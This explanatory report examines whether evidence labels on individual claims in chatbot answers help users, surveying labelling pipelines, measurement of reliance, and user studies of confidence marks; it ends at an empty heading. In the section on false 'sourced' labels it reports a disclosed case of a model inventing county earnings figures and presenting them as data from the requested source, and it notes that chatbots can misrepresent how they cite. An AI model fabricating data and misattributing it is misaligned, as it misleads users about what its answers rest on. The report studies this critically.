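# Do evidence labels on the claims in AI answers help or mislead users?

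## What evidence labels are and how to tell whether they help

An evidence label is a short tag on one statement in an AI system's answer that shows what the statement is based on: a cited text, a step of reasoning, a guess, or one side of a dispute. Labels are meant to help readers tell which parts of an answer they can use as is and which they should check. They matter mostly for chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which run on large language models. These models are programs that learn from vast amounts of text how to produce new text. People ask chatbots about medicine, money and work, and often get several paragraphs of confident prose.

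An AI answer reads equally well whether or not evidence supports it. A model may copy one figure from a document, calculate another from it and guess a third, and it writes all three sentences by the same process. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), a study of how ordinary users judge chatbot answers, points out that fluent answers are not necessarily factual. A friendly manner may make misplaced trust more likely. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which users trusted a more conversational chatbot more, even when it gave them misinformation.

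The major chatbots carry a general warning that they make mistakes, but it applies equally to every sentence, so it doesn't tell readers which sentences to check. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) gives a medical example in which a model can have high confidence in the general facts in a response and low confidence in the details about listeria, a bacterium that causes food poisoning. Readers therefore have to judge each claim, meaning a single statement that can be true or false regardless of the rest of the answer.

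### Four labels on one answer

Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, work with a short quarterly report from a fictional company, Acme Corporation, whose total revenue reached $847.2 million. If a user asks what Acme's revenue was, a chatbot can point to that sentence. If the user asks whether Acme is doing well, no single sentence will do. The chatbot has to settle what "doing well" means, choose its evidence and turn a description into a verdict. Its answer might run like this, with a label after each claim:

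> Acme's revenue in the second quarter of 2025 was $847.2 million (sourced). That is 10% more than in the same quarter of 2024 (inferred). Revenue will probably grow again next quarter as new customers sign up (speculative). Acme was right to count the full value of its multi-year contracts in the quarter when customers signed them (contested).

The company and its revenue figure come from Sarkar and colleagues; the growth, the forecast and the quarrel over contracts are further inventions.

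"Sourced" means only that a cited text states the claim. A reader can find the $847.2 million in Acme's report, but if Acme's accountants made an error, the claim is wrong even though it is sourced. It can also be unclear whether a source states a claim. When Sarkar and colleagues put the revenue question to four commercial systems, one rounded the figure to "over $847 million", and another treated "revenue" and "total revenue" as the same thing, which may not be what the user meant. Finer schemes separate these cases, but in a four-label scheme they would probably all be labeled sourced.

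"Inferred" means the claim follows from stated premises by a step the model took itself. Suppose no document gives Acme's growth rate, but last year's report puts revenue for the same quarter at $770.2 million. The model subtracts to get $77.0 million, then divides by $770.2 million to get 10%. To verify this, a reader has to check two inputs and one calculation. The arithmetic is probably correct, and the greater risk is that the two figures don't measure the same thing, for instance because Acme has since changed what it counts as revenue.

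The forecast is "speculative" because the model gives no evidence that would establish it, though it may still be a good forecast. Neither report could show what customers will do next quarter.

"Contested" means that competent sources disagree. Suppose Acme's auditor accepts the company's treatment of the contracts, but two independent analysts argue that Acme should spread the revenue over the years in which it does the work. The sources must be competent because otherwise one unqualified dissenter could make any settled fact contested, so whoever assigns the label has to judge competence. The dispute also affects the answer's opening sentence. If the analysts are right, $847.2 million is too high, even though the report states it. A claim can therefore be both sourced and contested, and a labelling scheme needs a rule for which tag to display.

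The labels "speculative" and "contested" give readers a reason to be careful, while "sourced" gives them a reason to be less careful, so a false "sourced" label is the more dangerous error. *This Week in AI Docs* (Ball, 2026) describes a case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. A model answering a question about earnings in a California county could not retrieve the numbers, so it made them up and presented them as data from the requested source. A "sourced" label on those figures would have made the answer worse than no label. OpenAI reported this as a single instance, not as a measure of how often such fabrication happens.

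### Confidence marks, fact-check labels and AI notices

Other kinds of tag look much like evidence labels but give the reader different information. The most similar is the confidence mark, a word, number or colour that shows the system's own estimate of how likely a claim or answer is to be right. Warren and colleagues showed chatbot users designs that included "high" and "low" confidence, percentages such as 85% and 30%, and wording such as "I can't confirm this information".

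Likelihood and evidence often go together, but not always. The claim that Acme will still have customers next quarter is a prediction, yet it is very likely to be true. The $847.2 million figure is sourced, but it might deserve only moderate confidence if the analysts have a good case. The two kinds of tag also differ in how they help a reader check a claim. Someone who sees "inferred" next to the 10% knows to look for the premises and redo the calculation, whereas "70% confident" gives a reason to check but not a way to do it.

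A fact-check label is a verdict, such as "false" or "disputed", on whether a headline or social media post is true, and it usually comes from an outside party who has investigated it. An evidence label describes the support for a claim without ruling on its truth, and it may come from the same model that wrote the claim. The terms are easy to confuse because "disputed" on a headline has generally meant that fact-checkers reject it, while "contested" on a claim means that the question is open among people who know the subject. Much of the older research on warnings is about fact-check labels, so its findings apply to AI answers only by analogy.

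Notices that a text was "made with AI" concern its provenance, which OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes as where content came from and how someone created or edited it. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to make generated text detectable by software, and the companies have responded with watermarks, which are statistical patterns in word choice that software can find but readers cannot see. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, a detected mark indicates only that Claude may have processed the text, perhaps just to proofread or translate it.

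All four claims about Acme would carry the same watermark, whether they were quotations or guesses. Ball quotes OpenAI's caveat: "A watermark does not verify accuracy." Watermarking claim by claim would also be difficult, because most claims are a single sentence and the watermark is harder to detect in shorter passages. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI's detector found the watermark in about 80% of psychology passages of roughly 150 words and about 95% of passages twice that long.

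### What current products display

Citations are the most common feature in current AI products that resembles an evidence label. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* says that answers based on a web search may include citations in the text and a "Sources" button that opens a list of cited pages and other relevant links. OpenAI warns that citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and advises users to open the source and check that it supports the answer. In August 2026, Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI Makes The ChatGPT Sources Less Visible* reported that ChatGPT sometimes hid the button in a "More actions" menu, either as a test or as the start of a wider change.

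Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps* similarly describes links within Gemini's responses and a "Sources" button below them, and notes that some responses have neither. Warren and colleagues also list Claude among the commercial systems that present sources as citations or links.

A citation comes close to a "sourced" label if the cited page states the claim. A missing citation is much harder to interpret, because the sentence may be an inference, a guess, or a fact so familiar that the system gave no reference. Neither OpenAI's nor Google's help pages on sources describe separate marks for inferred, speculative or contested claims.

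An older Google help page, *Double-check responses from Gemini Apps*, describes a button that ran a Google search on the statements in an answer and then highlighted them in colour. Green meant the search had found content likely to be similar to the statement. Orange meant it had found content likely to be different, or nothing relevant. Google left statements unhighlighted if it had too little information to evaluate them or if they did not convey facts. Google's current page on sources does not mention the button, so the company may have withdrawn it.

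The colours show how easily one tag can merge different situations. Orange covered both statements that the web contradicts and statements about which the web has nothing. On the Acme answer, the 10% growth could have turned orange because nobody had published the calculation, and the accounting claim could have turned orange because analysts dispute it. A reader should treat those two cases differently. Green linked to similar content, but Gemini had not necessarily used that content in writing the answer, so the link did not show what the claim was based on. Microsoft's *Google Gemini*, an entry on how the product meets a design guideline, treats the colours as a visual expression of uncertainty. That seems right, because they were closer to a confidence mark than to an evidence label.

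Asking the chatbot where a claim came from is not a reliable way to find out. Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* says that Gemini can misrepresent how it works, including how it cites sources.

### Measuring whether labels help

To tell whether evidence labels help people judge AI answers better overall, we need to know how the labels affect belief in correct answers as well as in false ones. McVerry reports that verification tools can help users become more sceptical of AI-generated information. That scepticism is right when the information is false, but it could also lead users to doubt correct answers.

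Trust is an attitude towards the AI, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on what it says. The two can differ. For example, someone with no time to check an answer may use it even though they distrust the chatbot. Researchers often study both with a judge–advisor experiment, in which the AI gives advice and the participant makes the final decision. Villavicencio and colleagues explain that researchers measure behaviour in these experiments in ways such as counting how often participants agree with the AI and how often their final answers are right, and use questionnaires to measure trust in the AI and participants' confidence in their own judgement.

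Overreliance is accepting what the AI says when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting what it says when it is right. Reducing one can increase the other. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct responses. Discernment accounts for both errors. It is the share of right claims a reader accepts minus the share of wrong claims the reader accepts. A reader who accepts every claim or rejects every claim scores zero.

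Calibration is how well confidence matches accuracy. If a system labels a large set of claims "80%", about 80% of them should turn out to be right. Readers' confidence can be tested the same way. Good calibration does not guarantee useful labels. A system that is right 80% of the time and labels every claim "80%" is perfectly calibrated, but its labels don't help readers tell the right claims from the wrong ones.

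An example with invented numbers shows how these measures can differ. Suppose that 80% of a chatbot's claims are right. Without labels, readers accept 85% of the right claims and 55% of the wrong ones. One set of labels makes readers warier of all claims, so they accept 75% of the right ones and 45% of the wrong ones. Another set makes them warier mainly of the wrong claims.

| | No labels | Labels that lower acceptance of everything | Labels that mainly lower acceptance of wrong claims |
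|---|---|---|---|
| Right claims accepted | 85% | 75% | 80% |
| Wrong claims accepted | 55% | 45% | 25% |
| Discernment | 30 points | 30 points | 55 points |
| All claims accepted | 79% | 69% | 69% |
| Claims judged correctly | 77% | 71% | 79% |

Both sets of labels cut overall acceptance from 79% to 69%, so a study that measured only how often people accepted the AI's claims would find no difference between them. But the labels that make readers warier of everything leave discernment at 30 points and lower the share of claims that readers judge correctly from 77% to 71%. Of every 100 claims, 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Readers without labels accept 68 of the right claims and reject 9 of the wrong ones, so they judge 77 correctly. Warier readers reject 2 more of the wrong claims but also 8 more of the right ones, so they judge 71 correctly.

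If *p* is the share of claims that are right, *a* the share of right claims that users accept and *b* the share of wrong claims they accept, then discernment is *a* − *b*, and the share of claims users judge correctly is *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*). If labels lower *a* and *b* by the same amount *d*, discernment does not change, but the share judged correctly changes by *d*(1 − 2*p*). When *d* is ten points, that share falls by six points if 80% of the claims are right and rises by six points if only 20% are.

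Readers who make fewer correct judgements can still be better off overall, depending on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the example, general wariness is still better if believing a wrong claim does more than four times the harm of rejecting a right one. That could well be true of a drug dose, but it is less likely for a question about gardening. Rejecting a right claim can also do little harm. A reader who doubts the $847.2 million, opens Acme's report and finds the figure there has lost only a minute.

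The share of AI answers that are right also matters when interpreting experiments. Villavicencio and colleagues gave each participant eight medical questions, four with a correct AI answer and four with an incorrect one. With that even split, the labels that lower acceptance of everything would leave the share of answers judged correctly at exactly 65%, so they would look harmless. An even split is useful for measuring discernment because it includes plenty of wrong answers, but the overall accuracy it yields does not carry over to a chatbot that is right most of the time.

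## How an answer is split into claims and each claim is labelled

The four claims about Acme came already labelled, but a working system has to produce the labels itself, in about six steps. It splits the answer into claims, restores the context each claim lost in the splitting, searches for sources, tests whether a source supports the claim, looks for sources that disagree, and picks a label. Mistakes in one step carry into the next, and the finished label doesn't show whether the earlier steps went well.

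### Splitting the text and restoring context

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a Microsoft Research method that uses a language model to split an answer into claims. For each sentence, Claimify first removes anything that can't be verified, then looks for wording with more than one possible reading. Finally, it breaks the sentence into claims that make sense on their own, adding words implied by the context in square brackets.

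The second sentence of the Acme answer was "That is 10% more than in the same quarter of 2024". Claimify might turn this into "[Acme's revenue in the second quarter of 2025] was 10% higher than in the same quarter of 2024". The brackets mark words the model added based on its interpretation, which is less reliable than what the sentence states outright.

Some sentences can be read in more than one way. In Metropolitansky and Larson's example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B", AI may have advanced both fields at both companies or one field at each. Claimify settles on one reading only if a group of readers, given the question and the surrounding text, would probably agree on it. If the text mentions that Company A builds solar panels and Company B cuts farms' water use, Claimify rewrites the sentence to link each company to its own field.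 If the text only calls both companies environmental pioneers, Claimify marks the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and extracts nothing from it, not even the parts that are clear. With each of the three models tested, at most 5.4% of sentences were marked this way. In a labelling system those sentences would have no label, even though their unclear meaning is a reason for readers to be careful.

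The first stage is a bigger problem for evidence labels. Claimify keeps only statements that evidence can show to be true or false, so it would probably discard the forecast of Acme's revenue and the judgement that Acme was "right" about its contracts, the two claims that most need a caution label. Human fact-checkers set such statements aside too. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had annotators check 1,913 claims from chatbot answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Of these claims, 9% ended up as "unevaluable", a category that includes opinions. A splitter built for fact-checking therefore needs changing before a labelling system can use it.

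To test whether an extracted claim has enough context, Metropolitansky and Larson suggest comparing it with a version that includes all the context available, searching for evidence on both, and seeing whether the verdicts match. The verdicts can match even when the evidence for the extracted claim is about something else. Suppose an answer says that Miller has been described as the architect of President Trump's immigration policies, and the splitter shortens this to "Miller has been described as an architect". A search might find a John Miller who designs buildings. Both versions would be labelled "supported", but the evidence for the shorter one would be about the wrong man, which is a serious fault in a label meant to show what a claim rests on. For about a fifth of Claimify's claims, the missing context either changed the verdict or left it resting on evidence that did not support the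 full version.

### Finding sources and testing support

Niwa and colleagues then had a language model write a search query for each claim, using phrases that a government release or news report would probably contain. For Acme, a good query would include "total revenue", because the company's report uses that phrase. From the top 30 results, they kept up to ten pages per claim, all from a list of 1,397 approved web domains. They also fixed a reference time for the verdicts, since a claim about who runs a company can be true one month and false the next.

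The simplest test of a source is whether it supports the claim, yes or no. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models*, divide the "no" in two. Their scheme has three classes:

- **Attributable:** the reference fully supports the statement.
- **Extrapolatory:** the reference doesn't contain enough information to settle it.
- **Contradictory:** the statement conflicts with the reference.

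In one example, an answer puts German unemployment in 2020 at 4.31% but cites a page that gives 3.81%, so the answer contradicts its source. In another, an answer puts the price of petrol in California at $6.34 a gallon, but the cited passage gives only a national average and the fact that ten states were above $5. That answer is extrapolatory because the passage doesn't include California's price. The answer could still be right, and a better source might confirm it.

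*Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which tests clinical claims against word-for-word quotes from guidelines, makes a finer distinction between overstating a point in the quote and adding a point the quote doesn't mention. If Acme's report called its growth "strong", "record growth" would overstate the source, and "growth driven by new customers" would add to it.

The three classes cannot be converted directly into the four evidence labels, because Yue and colleagues test one reference at a time. Neither of Acme's two quarterly reports contains the 10%, so the growth claim is extrapolatory against each of them. The forecast for next quarter is also extrapolatory, even though it doesn't follow from the reports and the growth figure can be calculated from them with simple arithmetic. To recognise an inference, a checker has to ask whether the claim follows from several sources taken together.

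### What "supported" hides

Sarkar and colleagues argue that the label "supported" also covers too many different things. They asked four commercial systems about Acme's revenue. One repeated only the figure, one quoted the words around it, one rounded it and one rephrased it. All four answers would be labelled "supported" if the only other choice were "unsupported".

Their simplest example uses the source sentence "The cat sat on the mat". Asked what the cat sat on, a system can quote the sentence or paraphrase it as "It sat on the mat". If the question is whether the cat is able to sit, the answer is a deduction. If the question is whether an animal sat on the mat, "yes" is a deduction that also assumes that a cat is an animal. The answer to "Is Acme doing well?" has the same structure, but it depends on a much less obvious assumption about what counts as doing well.

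Sarkar and colleagues propose a taxonomy of the ways a source can support a claim, which would include quotation, paraphrase, deduction, induction and support that depends on an assumption. The reason for separating these is that they need different amounts of scrutiny. Readers can confirm a quotation by finding it, but they have to think about a deduction, and they rarely have time to examine every claim. Sarkar and colleagues also worry that a "supported" label may stop readers from asking how the source supports the claim. They have not yet tested the taxonomy on annotators or readers.

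Smaller taxonomies already exist, but their boundaries are hard to draw. *TROVE* (Zhu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) sorts the links between a sentence and its sources into quotation, compression, inference and "others". *GenProve* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the first three for a model that labels its own sentences as it writes. But *TROVE* counts a paraphrase as compression, while *GenProve* counts a close paraphrase as quotation. This difference matters little for evidence labels, because the claim is "sourced" either way.

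The boundary around "inferred" matters more. *VisProve* (2026), which covers questions about scientific documents, defines inference as content that the evidence does not state and that takes comparison, calculation or deduction to reach. Acme's 10% fits that definition well. *LLMpedia* (2026) tells its checker to mark a claim "supported" if the evidence states it or it follows directly from the evidence, so the 10% would probably count as supported. *AttributionBench* (2024) tells its judge to be suspicious of support that needs significant interpretation, but also not to be too strict with a vague claim that a reader could still infer.

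People don't fully agree on the labels either. Zhu and colleagues measured agreement between their annotators with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa for the type of relation ranged from 0.49 to 0.62, and in every group of texts it was lower than kappa for which source sentences were relevant. More categories would probably lower agreement further. Sarkar and colleagues warn that assumption-based categories can multiply, because almost any inference has some unstated premise. A workable rule may be to label a claim as inferred whenever a reader who has found the cited passages would still have to calculate or reason to reach it.

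### Looking for disagreement and assigning the label

A system that stops at the first supporting source will never label anything contested. For the claim about Acme's contracts, it would find the auditor's approval and stop searching. It also has to search for criticism and decide what to do if it finds any.

Some schemes use the same label for conflicting evidence and insufficient evidence. *Beyond Questions* (2026) instructs its judge to answer "cannot be determined" when the evidence both supports and contradicts a statement, and also when the passages don't settle the matter. Other schemes use separate labels. *Contradiction to Consensus* (2026) lists a fact-checking dataset called AVeriTeC that has one label for "conflicting evidence/cherrypicking" and another for "not enough info".

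These schemes also define a dispute differently. *FactReview* (2026), a system for reviewing research papers, marks a claim "Questioned" when the evidence on the two sides is equally strong, and shows both sides to the reviewer. If the auditor's case on the contracts were somewhat stronger than the analysts', the claim would not get this label, even though competent people would still disagree. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) has a broader category, "uncertain", for claims with relevant but inconclusive evidence. A single inconclusive study could put a claim there without anyone disputing it. "Contested" falls somewhere between these two categories, and applying it requires a judgement about who is competent, which neither rule provides.

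The last step turns all this into one label. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (Ozturk and Aydiner, 2026) does this with numerical thresholds. A claim is "speculative" if its evidence score is below 0.05, and "contested" if its evidence score is at least 0.20 but its coherence score is below 0.40. Rules for "outdated", "stable", "probable" and "uncertain" follow, and the first rule that fits determines the label. For example, a claim with fairly good evidence but low coherence can fit both "contested" and "probable", and it is labelled "contested" because that rule comes first. Fixed rules make the labels repeatable and open to inspection, but the scores can still be wrong. Ozturk and Aydiner, who work for the company that develops the system, state that the labels do not establish that a claim is correct.

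### Where each label breaks

**Sourced.** A support test compares the claim only with the source. The judge in *Verifiable by Construction* may not use outside knowledge, which keeps it from passing a claim just because it sounds right. But a claim that repeats an error in the source also passes. For one example in their test data, Yue and colleagues took an encyclopedia passage that traces the phrase "thorn in the flesh" to the apostle Paul and changed the name to John. Against the altered passage, the correct answer, Paul, counts as contradictory, and "John" would count as attributable.

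Restricting the search to approved sources reduces the problem but can't remove it. The list that Niwa and colleagues used includes the websites of companies on the Tokyo Stock Exchange because listing rules govern what those companies publish. A similar list would include Acme's report, along with any mistake in it.

**Inferred.** The 10% figure holds only if Acme counted revenue the same way in both years, and the label "inferred" leaves out that condition. *SciTrue* (Tan, Li and Gahegan, 2026) describes a checker for scientific claims that records whether a source supports or refutes a claim fully or only conditionally, and lists the conditions, such as a small sample or a study on mice rather than humans. An evidence label could also include conditions, as in "inferred, assuming the same accounting in both years". There are too many unstated premises to list them all, so the system would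 have to pick the ones that could plausibly be false. I expect that choice to be the hard part.

If the search misses last year's report, the checker lacks the evidence to derive the 10% and may label the claim **speculative**, although with the report a single division would confirm it. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) traces errors to the step that caused them. When evidence was easy to find, the checker had all the reference evidence in 56 of 62 errors. When evidence was harder to find, it was missing from the collection in 37 errors, present but not retrieved in 28, and complete in 20.

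Models also fail to open pages they find in a search. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), one model endorsed an outdated sports claim in 14 of 50 cases when it had to pick the right page from a search menu, and in none when that page was in its prompt. The model opened no pages in any of the 14 failures.

Checkers also differ in how they label a claim that the evidence doesn't mention. *LLMpedia* strictly labels such claims "insufficient", never "refuted", while *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* puts a substantive absence of evidence under "refute", on the principle that a claim shouldn't be accepted without support. Readers can't tell from either label whether the search worked. Ozturk and Aydiner require a system to record a missing measurement as missing, with a reason, and not as zero. Under their thresholds, a zero would make the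 claim speculative, whereas the system skips that rule if the score is missing. A four-label scheme needs something similar, such as a "not checked" state for claims whose search failed.

*The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) describes false balance, where a text presents opposing views as equally credible even though the evidence or a clear consensus favours one side. A checker that labels a claim "contested" just because it finds a source on each side will reproduce this bias.

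Filtering sources by quality reduces the risk but creates the opposite one, that the label will miss a real dispute. Niwa and colleagues exclude blogs because it is often unclear who wrote them and who is responsible for them. If the two analysts who object to Acme's accounting publish in a newsletter, such a filter would remove their objections. *SciTrue* shows citation counts and journal impact figures where available, which may help with scientific claims but would be little use for judging accountants.

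### Who or what assigns the label

Labels can come from a separate checker that runs all these steps. Alternatively, the model that wrote the answer can label its own claims by what they are based on, or the system can estimate the claims' reliability from signals in how the model generated them.

The model's own report is the easiest to get, and it might contain information that no outsider has. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) studied how four fairly small models report whether an answer came from a supplied document or from their own knowledge. For example, a model might read "The capital of France is Tokyo", answer "Tokyo", and report that it used the document. Removing or replacing the document after the model answered, but before asking about the source, never changed the report. The researchers then replaced the model's stored internal state for the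 question and answer with the state from another run, which had the same question and answer but a different document. After this swap, the report always matched the other run.

So these reports depend on traces left while the model was answering, not on a fresh look at the document. That is encouraging, but the experiment kept only runs in which the original report was as expected, so it doesn't show how often such reports are accurate in general. The reports also describe where the model got its answer, whereas "sourced" describes whether a document supports it. A model that answered "Paris" from memory still reported using its own knowledge after the researchers inserted a document stating that Paris is the capital.

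In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) found that for up to 57% of citations, the model had not genuinely relied on the cited document. Such a citation can still earn a correct "sourced" label, because the label requires only that the document states the claim. The label therefore doesn't show how the model arrived at the answer.

One of the two main kinds of generation signal is the probability a language model assigns to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word. Low probabilities can indicate uncertainty. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small statistical model to convert such signals into the probability that a piece of text is factually supported, then used the result to rank what readers should inspect first. This requires access to the token probabilities, which closed systems may not provide (*Claim-Level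 Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, 2026).

The other kind of signal needs no such access. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) describes a method in which the system asks the same question several times and checks how well the other answers support each claim in the first. But a model can repeat a mistake. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 models, with 50 attempts at each question in a run. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its attempts in 77% of cases on a set of graduate-level science questions, and in 48% of those cases that answer was wrong. Newer models will make fewer such errors, but consistency alone still can't show whether an answer is right.

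Even perfect signals would produce a confidence mark, not an evidence label. The $847.2 million and the 10% might both appear in all 50 attempts, but that agreement would not show that one is a quotation and the other a calculation.

Only a checker with access to sources can point to the passage behind a claim or find that other sources dispute it. This is also the most expensive option. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim for human verification, or roughly $85 for an average answer, so a chatbot would have to use an automatic checker, which makes errors of its own. It is probably best to use generation signals to choose which claims to check first, and to use the checker to assign the labels.

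### Words, claims, sentences or whole answers

A single label on a whole answer is simple to display but gives readers little information. The answers that Niwa and colleagues studied contained 11.3 claims on average, and only a quarter of the claims directly answered the question. Of the claims that the evidence could settle, 21% were wrong. A single label would have to average over the claims or reflect the worst of them, and in either case readers would not know which claims to check.

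Sentences are easy to identify and tag, but they often mix kinds of support. For example, "Acme's revenue was $847.2 million, 10% more than a year earlier" combines a sourced claim with an inferred one. Wei and colleagues allow several source links per sentence, each with its own relation. This is accurate but gives the reader more to decode.

Labelling individual claims solves that problem, but there is no natural point at which to stop splitting. Metropolitansky and Larson show that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" can be split into one claim per state, and then further into "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". Splitting that far would give the reader too many labels on trivial facts. The system also rewrites the text when it extracts claims, so it has to work out which words on the screen each label applies to.

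Labels on single words are the most precise, and they suit token probabilities, which exist at that level. They can show that only the "10%" in a sentence is in doubt. But "10%" is true or false only as part of a statement, so a word can't be inferred or contested by itself.

When Mei and colleagues asked 12 people to highlight anything doubtful in long chatbot answers, the participants marked single words, sentences, whole passages and relations between statements. One participant noticed that an answer described something as observed in 1054 and later as first detected in 1968. Labels on separate claims could miss this conflict, because each claim might have its own source. Claims are still the best unit for assigning evidence labels, because a claim is the smallest piece of text that evidence can support or contradict. A system could show each label on the few words that matter and add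 a separate note where two claims conflict.

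## What readers take a label to mean

A checker can choose the right label and still mislead readers who understand it differently. Most of the evidence on how people read such labels comes from related wordings, mainly confidence marks on chatbot answers and words such as "likely" in scientific reports.

### Four readings of "confidence"

In March 2025, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people in the United States, aged 16 to 29, who used AI at least weekly. Each looked at images of a chatbot discussing a drug's side effects, with a high-confidence mark under one reply and a low-confidence mark under the next. All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what confidence meant.

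Some readers took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was right, so they would expect three wrong claims in a 20-claim answer marked "85%". One thought it measured how closely the answer matched its source, with a full score meaning "100% accurate to what the source said". Another took high confidence as proof that the system had already checked the answer, saying "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that".

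The last reading is the most worrying, because people who hold it treat a mark of likelihood as a reason not to check. Another interviewee planned to use the same mark to decide "how much research I should put in myself". Several people switched between meanings within one interview, so sorting users by preferred meaning wouldn't solve the problem.

Most interviewees preferred percentages to "high" and "low" because numbers seemed more exact. Some objected that a percentage is vague if nobody explains how the system calculated it. Their objection is reasonable, since people can agree on the number and still disagree about what it measures.

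Links can also make an answer seem better researched than it is. One interviewee said a link suggested that the AI had actually done research, although the same interviewee had followed AI links to websites that didn't exist.

Eight young people are enough to show that these readings exist, but not how common they are. The survey that followed in May 2025, of 1,000 US adults who used AI at least once a month, doesn't show this either, because respondents weren't asked what they took "confidence" to mean. In that survey, 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot lacked confidence in health advice, compared with 59% for everyday questions such as recipes. Yet asking the AI for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often looked for information elsewhere or reviewed the AI's sources. Evidence labels may suit these habits better than confidence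 marks do, because the labels point readers to something they can inspect.

### The same mark on right and wrong answers

In their June 2025 experiment, Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 US adults a screenshot of one chatbot conversation. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The chatbot's answer was either right or wrong. The wrong answer about labetalol, for example, gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

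Some participants saw no mark. Others saw "high" or "low" confidence in a small label or a more prominent bubble, a figure of 85% or 30%, source icons alone, or source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence. The researchers assigned the marks at random, so right answers were no more likely than wrong ones to get a high mark.

Participants then rated the answer's accuracy on a five-point scale, where 3 meant "partially accurate" and 4 meant "mostly accurate". Answers with a high-confidence mark averaged 3.77, and those with a low-confidence mark averaged 3.62. The effect was small, about a sixth of the usual spread (standard deviation) in people's ratings. Both averages are for marked answers, so they don't show how having a mark compares with having none.

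Among the same participants, right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so a mark placed at random moved readers about as much as whether the answer was right. The mark affected ratings of both right and wrong answers, with no reliable difference between the two. Readers in this experiment had little ability of their own to catch a misplaced mark.

The design of the indicator mattered less. Perceived accuracy did not differ reliably between any two kinds of indicator. Before participants learned whether the answer was right, they trusted the chatbot slightly more with small confidence labels or source icons than with percentages, even though most interviewees had preferred percentages. These averages combine high and low indicators, and "30%" may sound worse than "low confidence". Source icons had no low version, which makes their advantage harder to interpret.

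The researchers then revealed whether the answer was right. Trust in the chatbot rose by 0.45 points on average after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one, and the kind of indicator no longer made a reliable difference. Trust fell further when a wrong answer had been marked high-confidence. The interviewees had expected to react this way. They found low confidence in a right answer confusing but acceptable, whereas one said of a confident error, "I would probably not use AI again". The larger fall after confident errors may partly reflect a higher starting point, since high-confidence marks had raised trust to begin with.

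Warren and colleagues suggest that this asymmetry favours conservative marks. Such marks make sense for a company that wants to keep its users' trust. The benefit to readers is less clear, because the experiment didn't measure what people lose when they reject a right answer.

Each participant saw a screenshot of one answer, with a mark that applied to the whole answer. Participants couldn't open a source and didn't have to act on what they read. They also had no other marks to compare theirs with, which may have weakened the mark's effect. The results can't show how someone would read a "speculative" label on one sentence when the sentence before it is labeled "sourced".

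### What models know and what readers think they know

People respond more strongly to expressed confidence when they see it vary. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, gave 301 people 40 questions each, with a model's answers and explanations. Participants estimated the chance that each answer was right, and the researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, calculated from token probabilities.

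The models' internal probabilities held useful information about reliability that their prose didn't convey. The measure was how often a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 50% for guessing. The models' internal confidence scored about 75% on multiple-choice questions and 78% on trivia. The confidence of readers who saw the models' ordinary explanations scored only 59% to 60%. These readers were also too confident overall on the multiple-choice questions.

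In a second experiment, the explanations opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers' confidence rose at each step, so they understood the order of the phrases. Long explanations, with a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, also inspired more confidence than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement of about nine words. The extra text didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with the bare statement, which is not a reliable difference.

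Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings where the phrase matched the model's internal confidence. In this subset, readers' confidence was closer to the answers' actual accuracy and better separated right answers from wrong ones than it had with ordinary explanations. This is good evidence that wording that reflects the model's confidence can help, but the researchers selected these ratings after the fact, and nobody in the experiment used a system that always matched its words to its confidence.

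Better judgements about the AI didn't lead to better answers, however. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers, and they chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions. They could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know enough to give a better one. A caution label will have the same limitation unless the reader can look the claim up.

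The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now old. The researchers chose questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, so only 50% to 63% of the answers in the question sets were right. The gaps would probably be larger or smaller with a current chatbot, but how people understand "I am not sure" is less likely to have changed.

### What probability words convey

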